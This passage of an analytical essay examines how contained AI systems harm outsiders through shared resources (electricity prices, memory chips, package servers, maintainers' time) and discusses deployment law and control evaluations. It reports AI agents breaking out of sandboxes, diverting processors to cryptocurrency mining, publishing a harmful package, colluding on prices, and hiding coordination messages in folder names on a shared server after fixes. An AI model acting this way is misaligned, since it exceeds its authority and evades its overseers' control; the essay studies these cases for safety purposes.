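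The forecasts are a more serious weakness. In January 2026, Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the previous auction's cost to data centres, including about $6.2 billion for data centres not yet built. PJM lowered its demand forecast for that year after the auction, according to Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure*. Customers may therefore pay for capacity to serve data centres that never open. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November, state ratepayer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it removes data centres from the forecast.

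The monitor wants data centres to arrange their own new power stations or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. This would resemble a fixed partition of a computer's memory, since data centres' demand would no longer set the price of everyone else's capacity. But the builders of the new stations would still compete with others for turbines and skilled workers. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged to protect consumers from price rises caused by data centres. Bowring says they cannot keep that pledge under PJM's current rules. PJM planned an extra auction for the autumn, but postponed it after the federal regulator approved only part of the plan. The regulator's objections were mainly about who should pay.

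### When more demand lowers bills

More demand does not always raise electricity prices. In a 2025 study, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that US states where electricity use had grown most in the preceding years tended to have smaller retail price increases, or even decreases after adjusting for inflation.

The likely reason is that much of the cost of a grid is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its network and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover that cost. If a data centre increases sales by 10 per cent and needs no new equipment, the charge falls to 9.1 cents. If the utility has to spend another $20 million a year to serve the data centre, the charge rises to 10.9 cents. Other customers pay less as long as the extra cost is below $10 million a year.

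The study is good evidence that not every new data centre raises its neighbours' bills. But its data end in 2024, before customers in PJM started paying the high capacity prices. A region with spare power stations and lines can spread their cost over more sales as demand grows. PJM is short of capacity, so extra demand is much more likely to raise prices there.

### Why economists often leave price effects out

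Economists use the term "pecuniary externality" for a cost that reaches an outsider through a change in price. They often do not count it as a market failure, because the seller gains what the buyer loses. A higher price for memory also directs chips to buyers who will pay more for them. A government that prevented the price increase would help a laptop maker but might leave the chips in less valuable uses.

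That reasoning assumes competitive markets in which people have good information and can borrow money and insure against risks. In 1986, Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz proved that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, the gains and losses from a price change generally do not cancel out. A suitable tax or subsidy could then, in principle, make some people better off and nobody worse off.

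For example, a small server maker might need a loan to get through a year of expensive memory. If the bank can't tell sound firms from failing ones, it may refuse to lend to a firm that would have recovered, and the firm then closes. The memory manufacturer's extra revenue does not make up for that loss. The theorem does not show how large such losses are in the memory market, or that a real government would choose the right tax.

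The assumption of competition is also doubtful here. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) concluded that the capacity auctions for 2025/26 to 2027/28 were not competitive. It also describes the high payments as a "wealth transfer". Customers may reasonably object to paying power station owners more, even if society's total wealth is unchanged. The shortage of reserves causes a different kind of harm. It exposes customers to a higher risk of blackouts through the grid itself, and no seller's gain offsets that risk.

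### The developer's purchases and the model's behaviour

None of these price rises depends on a model's choices. Companies order chips and power before the model runs, and sometimes before they have built anywhere to run it. A weather-forecasting program that used the same machines would have the same effect. It would therefore be unfair to call the price rises a failure of containment, which was never designed to limit what a developer buys.

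This harm is still a counterexample to the claim that a sealed system cannot harm outsiders. A proof of noninterference would not rule it out, because the proof compares a running model with an idle one on the same machines, and the laptop maker goes without the chips in both cases. The chips would have been available if the developer had never built the data centre.

A model's behaviour can add to the demand for memory chips and electricity. An agent that decides how long to work, or how many copies of itself to start, affects how many machines its developer needs. The agent in Alibaba's training runs diverted processors to cryptocurrency mining. A spending limit on each agent would restrain this behaviour, but it would not limit the demand from running more agents.

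It is also difficult to hold a single company responsible. PJM's latest auction fell short by 6,831 megawatts, so removing one 100-megawatt data centre from the forecast would almost certainly have left the price at the cap. Each company could truthfully say that its own data centre had not raised the price, although removing all of them would have saved $6.3 billion. With a separate auction for all data centres, nobody would have to decide which ones caused the increase.

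## What the cases share, where they differ, and when isolation does protect

In all seven cases, the harm passed through something that outsiders already depended on. The cases have little else in common. The data centres in PJM's region raised other customers' costs without any model choosing to do so, while the Claude model that published a harmful package spent hours working out how to do it. These differences determine which safeguards would have helped.

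| Case | Shared resource | How it carried harm | Did the system breach a boundary? | Did its choices matter? | Who lost | How fast | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The confined program of 1973 | Machine time and the bill | Signals | No | Yes, it has to encode the data | The customer whose data leaks | Seconds | Bills fixed in advance and reserved time slots |
| OpenAI's package server | The server's storage and capacity | Altered contents and exhaustion | Not for the notes; unclear for the outage; yes for the break-in | Yes, except perhaps in the outage | Other tests, then Hugging Face | Hours to weeks | Packages loaded in advance, with no shared server |
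| Training at Alibaba and DeepSeek | Processors, kernels and disks | Exhaustion and crashes | At Alibaba, yes; at DeepSeek, mostly no | At Alibaba, yes; at DeepSeek, mostly accidents | The developers' own training | Seconds, for a crash | Separate kernels; monitoring of processor use |
| Claude and the Python registry | A public package registry | Altered contents | No, the connection was open by mistake | Yes | Security vendors | Minutes | No permission to publish |
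| Mythos Preview and maintainers | Maintainers' time | Exhaustion | No | Little, since people sent the reports | Maintainers and their users | Weeks to months | Checking reports first and sending fewer |
| Pricing agents | A market | Signals and higher prices | No | Yes | Customers | Hundreds of rounds or more | Less information about rivals, in part |
| Memory chips and electricity | Factories and power stations | Higher prices | No | No | Other buyers | Months to years | More supply, or separate capacity for data centres |

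### What each case is evidence for

The break-in at Hugging Face, the tunnel out of Alibaba's cloud and the upload to the Python registry were failures of isolation, because each system reached the internet in a way its developer had not intended. These events support the old doubt about whether a developer can close every interface, but they are much weaker evidence about whether closing every interface would be enough to prevent harm.

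Harm that occurs while every sandbox works as designed is better evidence on that point. A program can send signals by varying a machine's load, agents can leave notes on a server they have permission to use, and a text search can crash a kernel that other tasks need. Pricing agents can keep prices high, and correct bug reports can exhaust the people who read them. Separate kernels would prevent the crash, but no sandbox would lower the prices, because the pricing agents are linked only through the market.

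The quality of this evidence varies. DeepSeek and OpenAI documented the crashes and the notes from their own records, and neither had an obvious reason to invent them. Most of the evidence on pricing agents comes from simulations. The counts of unpatched flaws come from Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) suspected "something fishy about the data" and criticised the company for withholding details. The curl project's records make the overload credible, although Mythos Preview caused little of it.

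Memory and electricity prices have risen because of the AI industry as a whole. The increases are evidence against the claim that a sealed system can harm nobody, but they are almost no evidence of how dangerous a particular model is. Maintainers are also overloaded partly because of the industry as a whole, since many people search the same code with different tools.

The case against inferring harmlessness from isolation is very strong, because one counterexample is enough to refute that inference and the crashed kernel is one. There is weaker evidence that shared resources are already a major way for individual AI systems to harm outsiders. Many of the documented losses fell on the developers themselves, and the largest came from an industry's combined demand.

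Who bears the loss also affects how quickly somebody fixes the problem. DeepSeek and OpenAI changed their systems after their own work suffered. Maintainers and electricity customers have to wait for other people, who may lose money by changing.

### Whether better engineering would have been enough

Many security specialists regard the 2026 incidents as ordinary engineering failures. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI's models got out because "someone left the door open", and that the company's account turned a control failure into an advertisement for its models. She quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told the technology news site The Stack that giving the sandboxed agents access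 to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". On this view, the isolation was careless, and competent isolation would have worked.

That explains the break-ins well, including Anthropic's, which depended on an open connection. But it does not cover OpenAI's message board, which Wijk and colleagues published their findings about four weeks after Klonick wrote. The agents did not need a software flaw to leave notes there, and they built a second board after OpenAI's first fixes. According to OpenAI, they put their messages on the second board in folder names instead of files. Engineers can patch a flaw that gives an agent administrator powers, but folder names are an ordinary feature of the software.

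Keirstead's remedy would also have prevented the notes, because without the proxy the agents would have had nowhere to leave them. But it works by removing a shared resource, as OpenAI did after the attack, so it supports the case for looking at shared resources as well as connections.

Testers sometimes give a model internet access on purpose, so not every incident in 2026 began with a mistake in the network settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took unauthorised actions. This case is not a counterexample to the argument from isolation, because nobody had isolated the model.

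Even well-configured protections can stop working over time. OpenAI writes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. It recommends that organisations keep using their own AI agents to attack their systems and check whether the protections still hold. An argument that relies on isolation therefore needs new evidence whenever the surrounding system changes.

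### Whether shared-resource harm is too slow to worry about

A critic could accept all this and still think that containment researchers were right to concentrate on escape. Memory prices rise over months and the figures are published, so buyers have time to adapt. Unlike a shortage, an escaped agent might copy itself, hide and work around each countermeasure, and it becomes more dangerous as models improve. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, told Scientific American that tests like OpenAI's had been normal for years, but that models had become more able to turn a failed test into damage to real systems.

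Several of the cases do not fit this description. A kernel crash is immediate, and outside machines ran the Claude model's package within minutes. Signals in a machine's load and traits in training data are hard to detect, and OpenAI's staff saw the message board but did not recognise its importance.

Visible harm can also be hard to stop. PJM's market monitor has published estimates of what data centres add to capacity costs, now totalling tens of billions of dollars, but the rules it objects to are still in force. By comparison, the damage disclosed from the attack on Hugging Face was limited.

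Shared resources can also make an escape worse. Wijk and colleagues found that agents on the message board reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. A few sought out agents with little working budget left and pressed them to take such risks. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. As the attack grew, 533 agents were using the board, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in.

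The critic is still right about the worst outcomes. None of the seven cases came close to a catastrophe, and an adversary that adapts is harder to limit than a shortage. A developer with time for only one safeguard should usually choose the one against escape. But if agents still share a server under that safeguard, they can use it to prepare an escape.

### Whether the argument proves too much

If depending on shared resources were enough to rule out calling a system safe, we couldn't call a bakery safe either. A bakery draws power from a shared grid, buys flour that others want and takes up its accountant's time. The same argument would apply equally to hospitals and weather forecasts, so it would give no reason to treat AI differently.

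Using a shared resource does not always do serious harm, as bakeries show. But a lack of connections does not establish a lack of harm, whether for a bakery or an AI system. People consider a bakery safe because its fuses limit the current, the grid has reserves, and one more buyer hardly affects the price of flour, not because it has no cable to the house next door. These are judgements about the size of the bakery's effect on shared resources, and a developer can make similar ones about an AI system.

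They are harder to make for AI agents than for ovens, because past use is a poor guide to what an agent will do. An agent with an impossible task may run for days, start more processes or use the server's folders in ways its designers never considered.

Developers can set out such judgements in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a "control argument", which holds that a system's design or configuration keeps it within its authorised capabilities. In the paper's example, the system has capabilities that could cause serious harm but cannot use them, nobody will modify it so that it can, and nobody will steal its weights. A system could meet all these conditions and still crash its neighbours by using up shared memory, because running a program is an authorised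 capability.

*AI Sandboxes* (2026) offers a way to avoid overstating the result. It describes a sandbox along fifteen dimensions and applies a weakest-link rule, under which a conclusion is only as strong as the evidence for the least supported necessary dimension. A reviewer should be able to "identify exactly where that conclusion stops". If a developer has tested the network controls thoroughly but never measured the load on shared services, the safety case can support a claim about unauthorised connections, but not a claim that other users will notice nothing.

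### When isolation is a good argument

The case for isolation is strongest when harm requires direct access. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) list examples such as unauthorised payments, deleted files, altered databases and data sent over a network. They prove that software around a model can prevent such acts whatever the model is like.

In their method, the model may choose any action from a fixed list, in any order, and the surrounding software either carries it out or refuses. A policy states which steps are allowed. It is a condition

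Π(s, a, e, s′)

on the state s before the step, the action a that the model chose, the effect e that the software produced, and the state s′ afterwards. The proof compares the real software with a simplified version of it. The two start in matching states. Each step of the real software matches a step of the simplified version, which leaves them in matching states again. Every step of the simplified version obeys the policy, and its matching real step then does too. It follows by induction that the real software obeys the policy at every step, for every sequence of actions the model could choose.

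The guarantee holds only if every externally visible effect available to the agent passes through the software's list of actions and appears in the proof. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. It explicitly states the premise that harm needs an interface. Moon and Varshney exclude bugs in the operating system, sandbox and hardware from the guarantee, and recommend using an ordinary sandbox as well. The load on a processor and the price of memory are not on the list of actions either.

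The method can still help with some shared resources. Since the policy can refer to the state, it can include a counter and refuse an agent's package requests after the hundredth. This limits each agent separately, so a thousand agents with their own counters could still make 100,000 requests.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes stronger hardware protection in response to the recent incidents. Each agent's virtual machine gets a partner that handles all its network and storage traffic, and the two run in separate areas protected by the processor. This would make it much harder for an agent to get round the controls or tamper with the logs. But if the partners of two agents both allow writing to the same package server, the agents can still leave each other notes there.

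To prevent harm that does not need direct access, a developer has to examine each resource that outsiders depend on. The simplest solution is to give the system its own machines and services, or a fixed part of them. In the tests where Anthropic's models attacked outside companies, the models ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data, so those stayed out of reach even when the network settings were wrong. This tested the separation only mildly, because the models were looking for targets elsewhere.

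If the system has to share a resource, it needs a fixed budget that fits within the spare capacity. Let C be the resource's capacity, D the most that everyone else needs at once, n the number of copies of the system and B the budget of each. The others get all they need if

nB ≤ C − D

The budget has to cover every copy, including those that agents start themselves. Huang and colleagues explain that on DeepSeek's platform, an agent with permission can create a subproject and pass on part of its quota, but cannot give the subproject more than the parent project's limit.

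C should be the capacity that remains after a failure. DeepSeek runs several copies of services such as package mirrors, and its network redirects traffic within seconds if one fails. Suppose three such servers can each handle 100 requests a second and together receive 240, which seems to leave room for 60 more. If one fails, the other two can handle only 200, which is 40 too few, so they may fail as well.

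An AI system can also cause harm through people's use of its output, which neither a partition nor a limit on machine time prevents. Isolation is a better argument for safety when few people rely on the output and they have time to check it. A model that writes a popular software library can affect everyone who installs it, many more people than a model whose answers go to two specialists could mislead.

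Suppose a county archive wants a model to transcribe old letters, and claims that the model cannot alter the archive's catalogue or delay its other work. The archive buys one computer, never connects it to a network and runs one copy of the model. Staff bring in scans on new discs and take the transcriptions out on paper. The catalogue is on another machine that the model cannot access. The computer draws at most 1.5 kilowatts from a circuit with 3 kilowatts to spare. The model produces at most 40 pages a day. Two archivists read every page before anyone else uses it, and they have enough time set aside to check 60 a day. Buying one computer does not noticeably affect the price of memory. The archive's claim is sound, though it does not cover a misread date that both archivists overlook.

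Suppose a payments company runs 500 coding agents on separate machines with no internet access, and claims that they cannot disrupt its payment service because they have no connection to it. The agents download packages from an internal server that the payment engineers also use. The server can handle 10,000 requests a minute and everyone else needs up to 7,000, which can leave as few as 3,000 for the agents. Each agent may make 20 requests a minute, or 10,000 in total. If the payment service fails while the agents are busy, its engineers may be unable to download what they need to repair it. The same reviewers who have to approve the repair also check the agents' code changes. The agents propose 300 changes a day and the reviewers can check 200, so the backlog grows by 100 a day.

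The company's claim fails even if every agent behaves well. To make the claim true, the company could give the agents their own package server, limit them to 120 proposals a day and reserve a reviewer for the payment service. The agents could still leave notes for one another on that server, so the company would need a separate server for each agent if it also wanted to claim that they work alone.

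## Where to draw a deployment boundary

A payments company can decide for itself how much of a shared server its agents may use. Lawmakers and AI developers face the broader question of when a model should come under stricter duties. Most decide based on whether the developer has released the model, who can use it, or whether it has a network connection.

These tests can give different answers for the same model. In April 2026, Anthropic's partners could use Claude Mythos Preview but the public could not, so it was deployed under an access test but not under a general-release test. Under a network test, the answer would depend on which machine the model ran on. None of the three tests accounts for the maintainers who had to deal with the model's bug reports, since they neither used the model nor had a connection to it.

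### Release as the boundary in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act draws the boundary mainly at release. Under *Article 3*, which the European Commission reproduces online, a developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A developer can also "put into service" an AI system, such as a chatbot built on a model, by supplying it to its first user or for the developer's own use in the EU.

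The Act has special duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, but its definition of them excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Article 2 adds two exemptions, reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. One covers systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

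The testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, according to the text reprinted by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. The Act defines such a test as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. But a simulated exercise in which an agent accidentally reaches the internet does not obviously fit that definition.

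The word "before" is a problem when a developer never plans to sell the model. OpenAI says the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype it did not intend to release. Read literally, the definition would keep such a model in its research phase permanently, no matter how much work it did or how many people that work affected.

Companies also use unreleased models for ordinary work such as writing code, which researchers call internal deployment. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public could use it. Pistillo, who works for the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such use. He thinks it does, unless the company developed and uses the system only for scientific research. Testing before internal use begins would stay exempt.

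One of his arguments rests on a clause that applies the Act to systems whose output is used in the EU, even if the company is elsewhere. This is the closest the Act comes to a boundary based on dependence, because the test is who relies on the output rather than who has access to the model.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also applies before release. Signatories agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, and to continue developing or using it only if they judge those risks acceptable. Pistillo warns that a duty to assess a covered model before its release does not settle whether the Act covers a model that nobody will ever release.

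### Internal use under California's SB 53

Under California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, a developer deploys a frontier model (one trained with a very large amount of computing) when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is evaluation. But the largest developers must also assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their frontier models, even if no outsider can use them.

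The law defines the harm much more narrowly. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Higher electricity bills and a backlog of bug reports would not qualify, however large.

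A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), describes American states as moving the boundary earlier. SB 53 counts the computing used in retraining towards its threshold, and an Illinois law lists development among the activities it regulates. But the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. The commentary predicts that the states will influence training indirectly, through risk assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits.

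### Whether the EU Act reaches the 2026 tests

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was looking into the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

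*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found them insufficient. The first topic in the office's requests was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That question is about interfaces, so a developer could answer it accurately without mentioning the other users of a shared server.

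Lawyers doubt that the Commission can act at all. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and that its drafters had never imagined agents escaping from tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports his comments and the reply of an unnamed Commission official, who accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but argued that it can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

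Scannell's reading of the wording is better, at least for OpenAI's prototype, because placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially, and an escape doesn't do that. The Commission's case would be stronger if the model was already on the EU market when the developer tested it, since the testing exemption covers only what happens before a model is placed on the market. The Commission could also argue that an escape is evidence of poor risk assessment by a company whose other models are on sale.

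Even if the courts accepted the official's policy, it would leave a gap because it applies only after an escape. Agents could disrupt businesses across the EU without escaping, by overloading a public package registry with permitted requests.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. As of December 6, a Commission spokesperson had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

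### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Both developers changed their deployment boundaries without waiting for the Commission. OpenAI included a plan of action in its technical report on the attack, and Anthropic published its measures on August 31. The table groups the main changes by what they do.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Close interfaces | Outgoing traffic only to approved destinations; no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work beyond a cached service; virtual machines for risky code | No internet in security tests by default, with a check before each one; outgoing traffic from computing clusters blocked by default (from work begun in April) |
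| Limit shared resources | Services that sandboxes can still reach isolated, restricted or replaced | Some shared internal services retired (from work begun in April) |
| Detect and stop misconduct | Monitors that read agents' reasoning; alerts for unusual volumes of traffic | A classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Remove reasons for misconduct | More training on staying within limits | A check that each task can be solved; written limits on targets and actions |

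Most of these measures close interfaces or monitor for attempts to open them. That approach suits the break-ins, and Anthropic's check before each test addresses the mistake behind its July incidents. The table lists few measures for shared resources, and Anthropic's comes from an effort that mostly predates the incidents.

OpenAI acknowledges that blocking direct internet access "proved insufficient" when agents could reach shared services. Its remedy is to stop agents from using those services to get around the sandbox, but this would prevent another message board only if the agents no longer shared the services. Alerts for unusual traffic might have warned staff of the overload on July 4, but they do not limit the load by themselves.

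OpenAI also plans to test the alignment of unreleased models that it uses internally or as teachers for other models. Unlike isolation, this addresses traits that pass from one model to another through training data.

### Listing what the system shares

A developer could instead draw the deployment boundary according to what other people depend on. Before a run, the developer would list everything the system uses that other people also use, such as processors, package servers, accounts and reviewers. A second list would cover everything people will use from the system, including code, training data, bug reports and advice. The developer would then set a budget for each item, small enough that the people who depend on it lose nothing important. A run that stayed within every budget would count as internal. If a run exceeded any budget, the developer would have duties to the people affected.

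The Code of Practice already requires part of the second list, since signatories have to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They could extend that description to the software and data that leave the company.

Suppose a developer wants to run 2,000 copies of an unreleased model as agents. A computing budget would keep their combined use within spare capacity, and a separate cap on requests would protect the package server.

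A money budget limits even purchases that nobody thought to list. If the agents can spend at most $50,000 in a market with sales of $50 million over the same period, they add no more than 0.1 per cent to demand. The short-run elasticities used earlier for scarce supplies add up to 0.3, so the price would rise by about 0.1/0.3, or a third of 1 per cent. The budget has to include the developer's own spending on the run, because hardware the developer buys for the agents is also unavailable to others.

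Human review could be the tightest limit. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of being paged that an alert is false. Suppose each agent sets off one alert per 200 hours of work. Then 2,000 agents would produce ten alerts an hour. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, two reviewers can clear only eight an hour, so the backlog grows by two every hour. The developer would have to add reviewers or run fewer agents. With 1,200 agents, there would be six alerts an hour, which would leave the two reviewers some time for alerts that arrive together.

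Anthropic had to impose a limit of this sort in spring 2026. It was producing training environments, the tasks and scoring programs from which a model learns, faster than it could vet them, and a person had to settle each case its monitors flagged. Partly for this reason, in April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments and returned them to use only after repairs. Reviewers still wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms.

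A publication budget would limit the packages, datasets, code changes and reports that an AI system can publish. Data for training a public model would count too. The budget should be zero for most security tests. For a project that looks for software flaws, it would depend on how many reports the maintainers can handle, so the developer would have to ask them.

### Permeable and sealed agent economies

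Budgets become harder to set when agents trade with one another. In the 2025 paper *Virtual Agent Economies*, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues call markets of AI agents "sandbox economies". Such an economy may be designed or unplanned, and it may be sealed off from the human economy or permeable, so that money and goods pass between the two. They expect current trends to produce an unplanned, highly permeable economy, with a risk that trouble among the agents will spread to people.

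A deployment boundary can be more permeable for one resource than for another. Suppose a developer sets aside 500 hours of processor time a night for 1,000 agents and gives each agent 100 credits to bid for it. A bidding war changes which agents get the hours, but together they still get 500, so nobody outside the group pays more for processor time or goes without it.

If the agents can exchange credits for dollars and rent more machines, the same bidding war can raise the price that a hospital pays for computing. A developer could forbid the exchange, but the agents could still use up the attention of people outside the economy. For example, they might earn credits by submitting bug reports and flood the maintainers who have to read them.

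Tomašev and colleagues discuss auctions as a way to share resources fairly among agents. An auction inside a fixed pool works like the separate capacity auction that PJM's market monitor wants for data centres. But a completely sealed economy would have little use, because people want agents to book real flights and repair real software. The practical choice is which resources may cross the boundary and how much of each.

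### Costs and objections

Drawing the boundary by dependence would slow research. Even the measures developers have taken so far disrupted their work. Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its wider security effort, begun in April, took about 150 product engineers off their usual work. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the EU Act already fails in many cases to account for how researchers work. Adding an inventory to every experiment would worsen that problem, and developers might respond by running fewer safety tests.

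Most experiments would not need a long inventory. A university group that trains a small model on its own computer and publishes only a paper can list its dependencies in a few lines. Regulators could require the full procedure only for runs that involve many agents, access to widely used services or large purchases.

A more serious difficulty is that the developer knows its own agents' limits but often doesn't know how much spare capacity other people need. It can ask the engineers who share its package server, but not everyone who buys memory chips. A budget based on a bad estimate could give false assurance, as a list of closed ports can.

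Critics could also object that such duties have no clear limit, since dependence can pass through any number of suppliers. The EU Act handles a similar problem by limiting which harms count. Its definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly", but only if the harm is as grave as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A rule based on dependence could combine a similar list with a minimum share of the resource, so that a developer whose run uses a tiny fraction of the spare capacity would have no further duties.

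A minimum share would exempt many of the purchases that together cause a shortage, such as the power for a single data centre in PJM's region. Energy regulators can deal with this better than an AI office because they can set rules for every large customer, including those that run no AI. Competition authorities also know more than an AI office about markets with few sellers, although tacit collusion may fall outside their powers too.

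Other laws can apply to an AI system before its release. Bot Mutiny reports that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face attack, and that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". The case need not depend on whether the model was on the market, but such a lawsuit begins only after the damage.

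Dependence is therefore most useful as a boundary for resources when the developer can limit their use and identify their other users. This is usually true of package servers, shared processors, reviewers and published output, but not of the world price of memory. A budget is most justified for maintainers' time, because neither energy law nor competition law protects volunteers from receiving more correct bug reports than they can read.

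## What control evaluations should count

A developer that sets a budget for a shared resource also needs to know whether its system would stay within that budget. The closest existing test is the control evaluation, which checks whether safeguards work against a model that may be trying to cause harm. A developer can rely on safeguards that pass without first determining the model's goals.

A control evaluation's result holds only for the harms the testers scored, the unit over which they added them up, and the environment in which they ran the model. If they find that no single agent takes more than 1 per cent of a server's capacity, they still know little about how a thousand agents running at once would affect that server, or how the agents would affect a second server left out of the test or a maintainer who has to read their bug reports.

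### What developers measure now

Most of the published figures come from a related kind of test, which measures what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports one in which Anthropic put its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside them. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

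Anthropic has a second test of this kind, called Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. In only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of scenarios, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, compared with 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026).

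Mythos 5.2 has a rate of at least 21 per cent in Siren and 3.1 per cent in the other test. The two tests use different scenarios and count different behaviour. Siren's figure includes looking outside the sandbox, while the other test counts only using what is outside it.

The instructions also affect how often models reach outside their sandboxes. In Siren, removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Removing sentences that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Anthropic stresses that the results are not estimates of how often its models leave their sandboxes in ordinary use.

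The fall from 39 per cent to about 3 per cent is good evidence that newer models stay within boundaries more often. But an agent that stayed inside its sandbox and used up all the machine's memory would get a perfect score in both tests.

Developers use such results in larger arguments about risk. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic makes eight claims to support its view that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell well short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would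 detect a higher risk if there were one.

If they are right, the case that risk is low gets weaker as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay the same. The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

### A thousand runs that each pass

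Suppose testers allow each run to use 1 per cent of a service's capacity, and every run passes because it uses only 0.2 per cent. If the developer then starts 1,000 runs at once, they demand 200 per cent of the capacity, and the service fails for everyone.

If other users leave 30 per cent of the capacity free, 1,000 simultaneous runs can use only 0.03 per cent each on average. Testing a single run cannot reveal that figure, because it depends on how many runs the developer starts. A control evaluation also has to allow for agents that try to use as much as they can. If the only safeguard is the limit of 1 per cent per run, 1,000 such agents could demand ten times the total capacity.

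Multiplying average use by the number of runs is not enough either, because demand comes in bursts. In one set of Amazon's training runs, Yan and colleagues found that requests for new sandboxes averaged 1.8 a second but reached 132 in a single second when two runs started together. A service built for ten times the average would have received more than seven times as many requests as it could handle in that second.

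Some resource use does not belong to any agent. In a stress test at Amazon, programs gave up waiting for sandboxes that then started anyway, and at the peak at least 4,181 more sandboxes were running than there were places for agents. Adding up each agent's use would have missed these extra sandboxes, and Amazon's engineers could find them only by counting sandboxes on the whole cluster. Amazon has since changed its software to clean up after abandoned requests.

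Rare misconduct adds up too. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a seriously harmful action, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such action in n runs is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

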